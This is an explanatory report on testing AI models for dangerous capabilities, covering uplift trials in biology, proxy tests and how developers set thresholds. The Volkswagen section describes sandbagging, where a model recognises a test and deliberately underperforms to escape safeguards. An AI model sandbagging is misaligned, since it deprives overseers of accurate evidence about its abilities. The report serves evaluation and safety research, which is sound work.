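Because the definition requires only that "some" elicitation within the budget works, a tester can show that a model has the capability by finding one that does, but can show that the model lacks it only by ruling out all of them.

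One success is therefore enough to show that the model can bring about the outcome under the tested conditions, whatever the route, provided that the outcome really occurred and would not have occurred without the model. Showing that the model raises the probability by at least d usually takes more than one run. If the baseline is 1 per cent and d is 10 percentage points, the model has to succeed at least 11 per cent of the time. One success in one attempt could be luck, but after five successes in ten attempts, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is above 22 per cent. The tester can then stop searching, because failures with other prompts would not change that result.

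Failures are much less informative. If a model fails 30 times out of 30 with one set of prompts and tools, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate with that set is below 10 per cent. Another 300 failures would lower that figure further, but they would be little evidence of how the model would do with different tools. Five styles of prompt, four sets of tools and three levels of computing power make 60 combinations, not counting fine-tuning.

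Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out what a developer would have to show in order to argue from failed tests that a model cannot cause a catastrophe:

- The developer's red team has found the ways in which users or the model itself could cause the catastrophe, and is about as good at finding them as real users and models would be.
- The red team has designed proxy tasks that a model would need to be able to do to carry out any of those plans.
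- The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning reliably brings out this kind of ability.
- The model will remain unable to do them during the period of use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.

They think the claim about the red team could be hard to justify, because the team probably won't find the best scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and helps it work through a task. The developer could argue that improvements in scaffolding will be small, or monitor progress and retest when better scaffolding appears.

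If a model fails a task even after training on examples of how to do it, Clymer and colleagues consider that strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least with the strategies those examples cover. But the developer still has to defend the whole list of assumptions to conclude that the model is safe, whereas a genuine success shows that the model has the capability without any of them.

### When the route can be ignored

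A test shows that a certain model produced a certain result under certain conditions. If a decision is about the same model, result and conditions, nobody has to infer anything from one case to another, so knowing the route would add nothing. If any of them differ, someone has to assume that the success will carry over, and whether it does depends on how the model succeeded. It follows that a decision-maker can safely ignore the route of a successful test when four conditions hold:

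1. The testers observed the harmful outcome itself, or a faithful and harmless copy of it, instead of a proxy.
2. The conditions matched the threat, including the actor's skill, the tools, the target and its defences.
3. The model can repeat the success.
4. The decision concerns the present model, not a later one.

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to release a model without safeguards, and the model breaks into a full copy of a company's network in 14 of 20 attempts while professional defenders try to stop it. The developer doesn't need to know whether the model was reasoning or remembering, because an attacker could use it against similar networks either way.

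The answer changes if the developer wants to know more than the test showed. If the test included no defenders, the developer needs to know whether defenders would have noticed the model's method. If the model succeeded only once, the developer needs to know whether it did so because of an accident of that run. If the decision is about next year's model, the developer needs to know whether the method improves with more training.

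Cybersecurity tests can come fairly close to meeting all four conditions. Tests for biological weapons have to rely on proxies, so they can't come that close, but a company may still be wise to add safeguards based on the results of a proxy test.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

The Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015 shows what can go wrong when test conditions don't match real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had to stay within a US limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how the company programmed its engines to meet the limit when connected to laboratory monitors. On the road, the engines switched to a mode that gave more power and better fuel economy but emitted more than 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen did this for nearly seven years before it was caught. According to Resources'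 *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions*, some of its engines couldn't meet the US rules without losing performance.

The laboratory test measured the right pollutant directly, its results were repeatable, and regulators were assessing the same cars that Volkswagen was selling. Its only flaw was that the results didn't match emissions on the road, because the engine ran differently in the laboratory to meet the limit. Repeating the test would have produced the same reassuring result.

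Makers of heavy-duty truck engines had done much the same in the 1990s. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested their engines at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but changed their settings after running for a while on the open road. Coglianese and Nash report that the trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, though they disputed the claim that they had installed devices to defeat the test.

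A mismatch can also occur when no one is trying to deceive. US regulators first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man, and manufacturers designed air bags that protected people of that size. Some of these air bags killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents, as Cary Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes.

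Volkswagen's deception came to light after a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two of the company's cars on the road. This supports the argument that outsiders can check results, because they needed only a more realistic test, not access to the engine's software. But US emissions rules combined a limit on the result with a ban on one way of appearing to meet it, the "defeat device". A car with such a device broke the law even if every laboratory reading was within the limit.

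Volkswagen's cars cheated to pass their tests, but a dangerous AI model would normally cheat by failing, so that it could escape safeguards. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging. Meta lists two abilities that could make a model behave differently in tests than in ordinary use: recognizing a test, and changing its outputs during tests to satisfy the developer. Because one success outweighs any number of failures, sandbagging can't undo evidence that testers already have, but it can stop them from getting any. Testers could respond by making tests more like ordinary use, as the researcher did with the cars, or by looking inside the model for the equivalent of a defeat device.

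In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Coglianese accepts that firms also game other kinds of regulation, but thinks performance standards may make gaming more likely because they direct attention to a narrow target and give firms more ways to hit it. He wants regulators to watch more closely how firms use this freedom, not to abandon such standards.

### Defences, users and timing

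Whether a model can cause a harm depends partly on things outside it. Suppose a model can exploit one kind of software flaw, and programmers then fix that flaw everywhere. The model hasn't changed, but it no longer raises the probability of harm by d, so under the formula it has lost a capability.

A capability defined by its outcome depends on the model, the actor using it and the target's defences, so it can change even when the model does not. Similarly, a key's ability to open a door depends on the lock, and a locksmith can end it by changing the lock. The definition works as long as it specifies the model, the actor and the defences. Jackson and colleagues complain that companies often fail to do this, leaving it unclear whether they are judging the model alone or in a given setting, and whether its user is a novice or an expert. Two testers could then reach opposite conclusions about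 the same model and both be right, because they assumed different settings or users.

People may use a product in unexpected ways even when it does exactly what a standard requires. US regulators once required medicines to come in containers that children would find hard to open. According to The Regulatory Review, many adults found the containers so difficult that they left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators eventually required that adults be able to open them too. Testing the container alone would never have revealed the problem, and testing an AI model on its own may similarly miss what happens when people use it.

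Testers can look for a dangerous capability before any harm occurs, because the definition refers to what a model could do if someone used it in a certain way. This addresses a more serious worry, which is that a definition based on harm may lead people to act too late. A company should not have to wait for an epidemic, for example, to decide that its model can help cause one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) goes further by proposing rules for models that "could" have dangerous capabilities, including models that nobody has yet shown to have them, because many of the precautions it recommends have to begin before anyone knows whether a model has such capabilities.

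That answer helps only with harms that someone has thought of, and Meta acknowledges that it can't anticipate every threat scenario. Many of the eventual harms from loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, may be unforeseeable. Instead of trying to list them, Meta uses earlier outcomes, such as a company losing the ability to evaluate a model before release or to monitor it in operation. These are still outcomes, but they come early enough for people to do something about them. Using them requires the further assumption that these failures of control lead to catastrophe.

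### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Measuring a capability, even perfectly, is not enough to estimate how much harm to expect. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on factors such as how many people want to misuse the model. In 2024, they thought companies were focusing on whether a capability might cause large-scale harm and neglecting how likely that harm was, which could make thresholds stricter than necessary.

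The same capability can add very different amounts of risk depending on how often people attempt attacks. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 per cent to 6 per cent. If ten groups attempt an attack each year, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.6 a year. If there is only one attempt every ten years, it rises from 0.001 to 0.006 a year, which is a hundred times less added risk.

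A company could use the same reasoning to choose d. It would take the largest increase in risk that it or society will accept, say 0.05 additional attacks a year, and divide it by the expected number of attempts a year. With ten attempts a year, the model could raise the chance of success by at most half a percentage point, compared with 50 points if there were one attempt every ten years.

Companies rarely know how many attempts to cause harm there will be. Governments have intelligence about malicious groups, while companies know more about their models and how people use them. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to give a low estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

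## Uplift studies: measuring what people achieve with an AI's help

Most thresholds for biological weapons refer to the help a model gives someone, often a novice. The most direct way to measure that help is to give a model to one group of novices but not to another, set both groups the same task, and compare how far they get. Researchers call this a human uplift study, and the difference the model makes is its uplift.

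These studies became more urgent in early 2025, when models began to outscore biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, explains that it was unclear whether novices could use such answers to do laboratory work.

### How a study works

A typical study has four steps:

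1. Researchers choose a threat scenario and recruit people who resemble the actor in it, such as students with almost no laboratory experience.
2. They assign the participants at random to work with or without the model. If participants chose for themselves, the abler ones might prefer the model, and it would get the credit for their ability.
3. They set a safe task that needs some of the same skills as the harmful one.
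4. They compare how many people in each group complete it.

The result can be a difference or a ratio. If p₁ is the share of people who complete the task with the model and p₀ is the share who complete it without:

**Difference = p₁ − p₀**

**Ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀**

A model that raises the completion rate from 50 to 60 per cent adds 10 percentage points and multiplies the rate by 1.2. One that raises it from 2 to 6 per cent adds only 4 points but triples the rate. The difference in percentage points is again the better guide to harm, because if 1,000 people try, the first model adds 100 successes and the second adds 40.

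Either number depends on the model, the users, the task and the baseline. Experts, for example, might gain less than novices because they need less help, or more because they can spot the model's mistakes. "This model gives an uplift of 1.4 times" is therefore incomplete without the users, task and baseline, just as "this medicine halves deaths" is incomplete without the disease and the alternative treatment.

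Like an outcome-defined threshold, a completion rate does not depend on how people reach the outcome. A participant who finishes the task counts as a success whether the model taught her the technique, gave her instructions to follow or did not help.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. The team assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use LLMs. The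 models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together they modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team used a harmless virus and kept the materials for the tasks unrelated to one another. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

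Before the trial, the team chose completion of the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) as the main outcome. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them. Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Ratio |
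|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, so each could easily have arisen by chance. The strongest result is for growing cells, where the model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent of the model group grew the cells successfully, against 62.5 per cent of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. But random assignment gives less protection against bias here, because people decided whether to keep coming after they knew which group they were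 in. One significant result is also less surprising when several tasks are compared.

### What the trial could have detected

The main result is only weak evidence that the models didn't help, because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without the models and 40.4 per cent with them, a difference they would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting with about 75 people in each group. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) were also too optimistic, expecting 12 and 27 per cent.

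Five people in the internet group finished, so a doubling would mean about ten in the model group, and even that would not have been statistically significant. If the models had no effect, at least ten of the 15 successes would still fall in the model group by chance about 14 per cent of the time, and the trial's threshold for significance was 5 per cent. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed at least 13 to meet that threshold.

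If the models doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would detect the improvement only about 29 per cent of the time with the exact statistical test the team used. Hong and colleagues put the chance of detection at about 36 per cent for a doubling of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which would raise the completion rate to about 12.3 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate would have required roughly 350 people in each group.

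The result is more useful as a range than as a verdict of "not significant". The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 9.9 points worse with the models to 6.9 points better. If a company had set its threshold at an improvement of 10 points, this would be fairly good evidence that the models fell short of it for these users and tasks. If the threshold were a doubling, which is 6.6 points here, the trial would leave open whether the models reached it. A company therefore has to say how much uplift it considers meaningful before it can use a trial to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

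Forecasters expected risk to rise by less than laboratory success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

### Why the per-task estimate is higher

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to LLMs multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval), and a probability of about 85 per cent that LLMs help at all.

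This figure is higher than the ratio of 0.79 for the core sequence because the two measure different things. The core-sequence ratio depends on only the nine people who completed all three core tasks, and two more completions in the model group would have raised it to 1.18. The higher figure uses everyone's successes on all five tasks, and the model group did better on four of them. The exception, assembling DNA, was a core task, so anyone who failed it also failed the main outcome.

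Unlike the simple count, the combined estimate also assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so good results on one task raise the estimates for the others. The statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32 even for the core sequence, where the observed ratio was below 1. This is a sensible way to use scarce data if a chatbot that helps with one laboratory task tends to help with the rest. But the participants' transcripts suggest that the chatbots were good at explaining how to grow cells and bad at choosing pieces of DNA, which would make the approach less convincing.

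*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes the results as a positive trend. That is a fair description of progress through the separate steps, but not of the full sequence. The estimate of 1.4 doesn't measure the uplift for making a virus from start to finish, because gains on single steps can multiply or disappear over a long process.

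### Written tasks and developers' trials

Novices gained much more from models of the same generation when the work was on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to LLMs raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a factor of about 3.5. The paper's figure of "4.16×" more accurate is the ratio of the odds.

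The study has weaknesses as an experiment. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without the models in a fixed pattern, instead of being assigned at random. Novices with LLMs beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Still, the gap between novices with and without LLMs is large and appeared on seven of the eight sets.

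On the eighth, a long virology problem, novices without LLMs scored slightly higher, at 58 per cent against 53. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they gave every participant the published paper containing the method, which left little for a model to find. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable. But their explanation is plausible, and it shows how much an estimate of uplift can depend on the baseline.

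The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between the two studies' results, but the studies also differed in their participants, time limits and scoring. They therefore don't establish that LLMs help with knowledge and not with practical work. A stronger comparison would test the same people on both a written problem and the corresponding laboratory task.

AI companies have also run their own trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also say that earlier uplift studies were very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. Small trials can detect a large effect, but they are poor evidence that a model is harmless.

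### The case for description

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should not design uplift studies around a statistical test. In the pilot study, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. After two attempts, four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet group had finished. Chemical analysis confirmed that three of the four in the ChatGPT group and two of the three in the internet group had produced proinsulin.

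A gap of one person provides almost no evidence about the size of the uplift. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the completion rates do not measure what the participants could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also think a single test is worth little, because people differ so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because the outcome is so hard to measure. They recommend dividing the task into segments that everyone can attempt, recording the mistakes in each, and watching how people use the model.

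The best example comes from sessions before the main pilot, in which a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. This observation shows what went wrong, which a completion rate would not, and it suggests that the problem might disappear in a better model. The text-based o1 did seem to solve it, although users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

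The case for watching people closely is strong, but the case against statistical tests is weaker. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But companies with capability thresholds do need one, because they must decide whether a model requires more safeguards. Detailed notes on ten people can show how a chatbot misleads novices, but not whether it raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points or by 20. Researchers can also combine the two methods, since a large trial can record how people work as well as whether they finish.

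Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend a task that very few people can complete without AI, because an easy task leaves little room for improvement. Hong and colleagues' core sequence was this hard, which is largely why it could not reveal a doubling. A very hard task works well for detecting a model that transforms what novices can do, but poorly for one that helps them moderately. Dividing the task into segments reduces this problem, because some segments will be easy enough for a difference to show.

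### What a completion rate hides

Hong and colleagues measured the effect of having access to LLMs, whether or not participants used them well. Some participants hardly used them, while others generated up to 1.4 million tokens, the small pieces of text that LLMs process. About 40 per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to judge the state of their cells. The trial's result averages over all these people, which is appropriate for predicting what typical novices would do with a chatbot. A determined attacker, however, might put more effort into learning to use it.

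However, participants who generated more tokens per session were not significantly more likely to grow the cells. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit, and it is hard to interpret because someone may ask more questions out of diligence or because their work is going badly.

Zhang and colleagues found clearer signs that people did not make full use of the models. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49 per cent, while novices with access to models scored 25 per cent. Most novices tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A novice can lose marks by rejecting a correct answer as well as by accepting a wrong one. But on a set of difficult short questions, novices with models scored 28 per cent, while the best model alone scored 21.

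#### Where participants stopped

If a study counts only finished tasks, a person who fails at the last step counts the same as one who never begins. Milestone scoring also gives credit for intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues used it by dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps and counting how many people in each group completed each one. The LLM group was ahead on 21 of them, all but the final step of assembling DNA. Depending on the task, the probability that LLMs helped people get further was between 81 and 96 per cent.

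More people in the model group got started, but these results don't prove that the group was close to success. Asking for materials counts as a step even if they are the wrong materials. Getting more people started may matter a great deal if novices usually give up early, but very little if nearly everyone gets stuck at a later step.

The completion rate also depends on the pass mark. After the trial, but before learning which participants were in which group, the team lowered the amount of virus required for success because it had given participants too little material to reach the original target. With the new pass mark, 14 people in the model group succeeded at producing a virus, although only 10 had reached the supposedly easier milestone, which used a different measurement. The change was reasonable, but a reader who saw only the completion rate would not know about it.

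#### Knowledge, manual skill or use of the tool

People who fail at a task despite a chatbot's help may have received bad advice, may lack the manual skill to follow good advice, or may not have asked for the right thing. We can't tell from a completion rate which explanation is right, and they lead to different predictions. Better models should fix bad advice. Practice, videos or laboratory automation might make up for a lack of manual skill. Training or a simpler interface could help people who don't know what to ask.

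Hong and colleagues' trial provides some evidence for each explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that novices needed to see techniques demonstrated. Yet growing cells, which depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, was easier than the team expected. Participants had the worst trouble with the chatbots when assembling DNA, a task for which the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but did not get the right materials at a higher rate. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

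A later analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organization RAND supports this account. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice, was not the only barrier. They contrast a mid-2025 model that recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to assemble them with a 2026 model that gets both right.

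Better advice from newer models weakens any argument that the 2025 result still applies. Many participants in that laboratory trial were working from wrong answers, so a more accurate chatbot could make a large difference, though it might have made little if they had failed mainly because of unsteady hands. Better advice does not prove that novices would now succeed, because nobody appears to have repeated the trial with models from 2026.

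Trials are too slow to repeat for every new model. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose using occasional large trials to find where uplift occurs, then building cheaper tests of those points to run on each new model. Under this approach, the record of how people succeeded or failed would be at least as valuable as the completion rate.

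### Guidelines for running and reporting trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines to make trials more reliable and easier to compare. It begins with the inconsistent use of the word "uplift". RAND researchers have used it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute has used it for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI has sometimes used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, which involves no human users.

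The guidelines rest on five principles. Four concern the conclusions that a trial can support:

- **Construct validity:** whether the task measures the ability that matters.
- **Internal validity:** whether access to AI caused the difference between the groups.
- **External validity:** whether the result applies to other people, tasks, settings and models.
- **Statistical conclusion validity:** whether the data are strong enough for the claim.

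The fifth is transparency, which includes giving other researchers enough detail to check the results and repeat the analysis.

The principle of construct validity needs some care in studies of misuse. The guidelines warn that a tool may raise scores without improving human skill. That would be a serious flaw in a study of education, where students are meant to learn. But in a study of misuse, a novice who can make a weapon only by following instructions he does not understand still counts as a success for the model.

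One threat to internal validity is that people in the control group may use AI anyway. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group said they had occasionally done so, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Another threat is that the model may change during the study. The guidelines recommend fixing the version, whereas Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as they came out, including GPT-5. Fixing the version makes it clearer what the trial measured, but updating it is closer to what a real attacker would do.

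The guidelines also set a significance level of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for novel claims about cause and effect. This would reduce false alarms but make real effects harder to detect. With completion rates as low as Hong and colleagues found, a trial would need more than 600 people in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. In safety testing, a missed danger may be worse than a false alarm, so failing to meet this standard should not count as reassurance. Under the guidelines, researchers should report the size of an effect and its uncertainty instead of relying only on whether it is statistically significant, which partly addresses this problem.

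Good reporting matters as much as good design when a company tests its own model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for what companies should publish about their tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, but many of its recommendations apply to both. Under the standard, companies should state which threat the test relates to, which version of the model they used, which safeguards were active, how they brought out the model's best performance and how uncertain the results are. They may give sensitive details to an independent body instead of publishing them.

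McCaslin and colleagues also want companies to state which results would indicate a dangerous capability and which would rule one out. For an uplift trial, this would mean stating the smallest improvement that would be worrying, and the number of participants needed to detect it, before the trial begins. STREAM assesses only how well a company reports its tests, so a badly designed trial could still satisfy it. But readers could at least see that the trial had too few people, or that the participants barely used the model.

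## Inferring harmful outcomes from substitute tests

Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus in their trial because nobody can let novices make a real weapon to test whether a chatbot helps them. Most tests for catastrophic capabilities face the same restriction. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the dangers are so severe that rules often forbid testing, and key evidence about malicious groups and the technical difficulties they face is confidential.

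Companies rely on proxy tests. A threshold defined by its outcome covers any route to the harm, but testers can't choose a proxy without some idea of the route. To write questions that test whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, they have to decide where novices get stuck and what help would get them past that point. If those assumptions about the process are wrong, the conclusion about the outcome may be wrong too.

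### Passing and failing a proxy test

In *Declare and Justify*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that a failed proxy test is reassuring only if a model would have to succeed at the proxy to cause the harm. A burglar who fails a lock-picking test may still climb through an open window. Inferring danger from a passed test requires a different assumption, that the tested ability would be enough to cause the harm when combined with whatever else the attacker has. Someone who can pick locks, for example, may still be unable to rob a bank.

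Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to justify relying on a model's failure on a substitute test when the danger comes from human attackers, provided the testers understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They don't see how to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, because it might find a method that no human would use and that doesn't require the tested skill.

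*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes as naive the argument that if a company's own testers can't cause proxy harm with a model, outsiders can't cause real harm with it. The argument needs other support, since an attacker may put in much more effort than the testers did.

To choose a proxy, testers usually look for a bottleneck, a step at which most attempts fail. As an invented example, suppose a project has four steps. A novice who reaches each step has an 80, 90, 10 and 50 per cent chance, respectively, of completing it. The chance of finishing the project is the product:

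**0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.036, or 3.6 per cent**

A model that raises the chance of success at the third step from 10 to 60 per cent increases the novice's chance of finishing sixfold, to 21.6 per cent. A model that makes success at the second step certain raises the chance of finishing only to 4 per cent. Testing whether a model helps with the third step is therefore much more useful, but the tester has to know, or guess, that the third step is the hard one.

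### How OpenAI judged Astra's biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) states the hypothesis that one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a known weapon is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI ran four tests of these abilities, in addition to red teaming, external tests and earlier laboratory uplift studies.

A test of troubleshooting is more convincing than an ordinary biology exam. The blog post *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a common objection to such exams, that a high score may show only that the model can repeat what anyone could have found with Google. It is harder to look up why a particular experiment went wrong. According to *AI and biological risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the research organization Epoch AI considers a virology test from SecureBio much more informative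 than some other biology benchmarks because it directly targets tacit knowledge. OpenAI uses a version of this test.

For each test, OpenAI chose an "indicative threshold", a score it takes as a sign of danger. The figures in brackets count refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Questions | How OpenAI set the mark | Mark | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322, some with images | Estimated 80th percentile, from a study of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
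| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108, on errors in published procedures | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, multiple choice | Experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, on unpublished procedures | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |

Astra passed three of the four tests, though it passed the tacit-knowledge test only on the adjusted score. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High.

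The result depends a good deal on how OpenAI set the marks. Three of them are based on the 80th percentile of a group of experts, but the mark for the tacit-knowledge test is a consensus of experts, which is harder to beat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the consensus on that test at 80 per cent and the 80th percentile of experts with PhDs at 63 per cent. If OpenAI had used the 80th percentile throughout, Astra would have passed the tacit-knowledge test by a third of a percentage point, even without the adjustment.

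Some of the expert groups were also very small. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile depends mainly on two or three people's scores, so replacing one strong scientist could have moved the pass mark by several points. But Astra would still have passed TroubleshootingBench unless the mark had risen by 12 points.

Comparing a model with experts also makes its passes and failures harder to interpret. Astra failed the test on published procedures and passed the one on unpublished procedures, the opposite of what one would expect from a model relying on text it had read. This is partly because experts did much better on the published procedures, which made that test harder to pass.

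The 80th percentile of experts is not obviously the point at which a model becomes dangerous in the hands of novices. A model that outscores most virologists may still be a poor teacher. But a model might also give dangerous help before it reached any of OpenAI's marks, because a novice who could phone an average virologist at any hour would probably get much further than one working alone.

In the system card, OpenAI says it is treating Astra as High as a precaution and that further laboratory uplift studies may change this conclusion. Elsewhere in the card, it states without qualification that Astra reaches the High level. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the tests give good reason to think the model knows how to troubleshoot experiments but don't show that a novice would succeed with its help.

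Anthropic reasoned in a similar way when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Ho and Berg (2025) recount in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the company described its stricter protections as "precautionary and provisional" and pointed to improvements in the model's knowledge of dangerous weapons. A company acting as a precaution only has to judge the argument for danger strong enough that ignoring it would be reckless, without proving that the test scores mean someone could use the model to build a weapon.

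*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) relies on much the same bottleneck hypothesis. It reports that leading models had become better than human experts at finding errors in biological procedures, and describes this as potentially "a concerning threshold crossing" on the grounds that carrying out the technical work is often the main barrier to building a weapon. Without that premise, finding errors in written procedures would be an impressive skill with no particular connection to weapons.

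### Why Astra did not reach the Critical level

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI considers a different actor, an expert trying to develop a dangerous new threat. It therefore expects different bottlenecks, including creative ideas and the design of new pathogens. The company used four tests related to design, all of them safe prediction tasks, and Astra fell short on each.

| What the model has to predict | Mark | Best result |
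|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a well-studied human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How readily certain viruses enter cells, using harmless stand-ins | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus of bacteria and its host evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The scores use different scales, so only the comparison with each mark matters. OpenAI set preliminary marks for the last three tests using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says choosing them was difficult. For the first test, it took advice from experts inside and outside the company. If that test's mark had been 0.5 instead of 0.6, Astra would have passed instead of failing, and so would its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. The other three scores are far enough from their marks that modest changes to the marks wouldn't affect the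 results.

Here OpenAI infers limited ability from poor test results, so it needs the assumption that Barnett and Thiergart describe, which is that a model that could help design a new threat would have to be good at these predictions. For the test on the human protein, OpenAI argues that the task is more constrained than an open-ended design problem, so a model that does poorly on it probably has limited ability to do the harder task. For the test on cell entry, OpenAI says that a model needs to reason about molecular structure, turn findings from the literature into numerical predictions, and use existing tools. This claim is about the process behind a good score, which is not part of the outcome definition of the Critical level.

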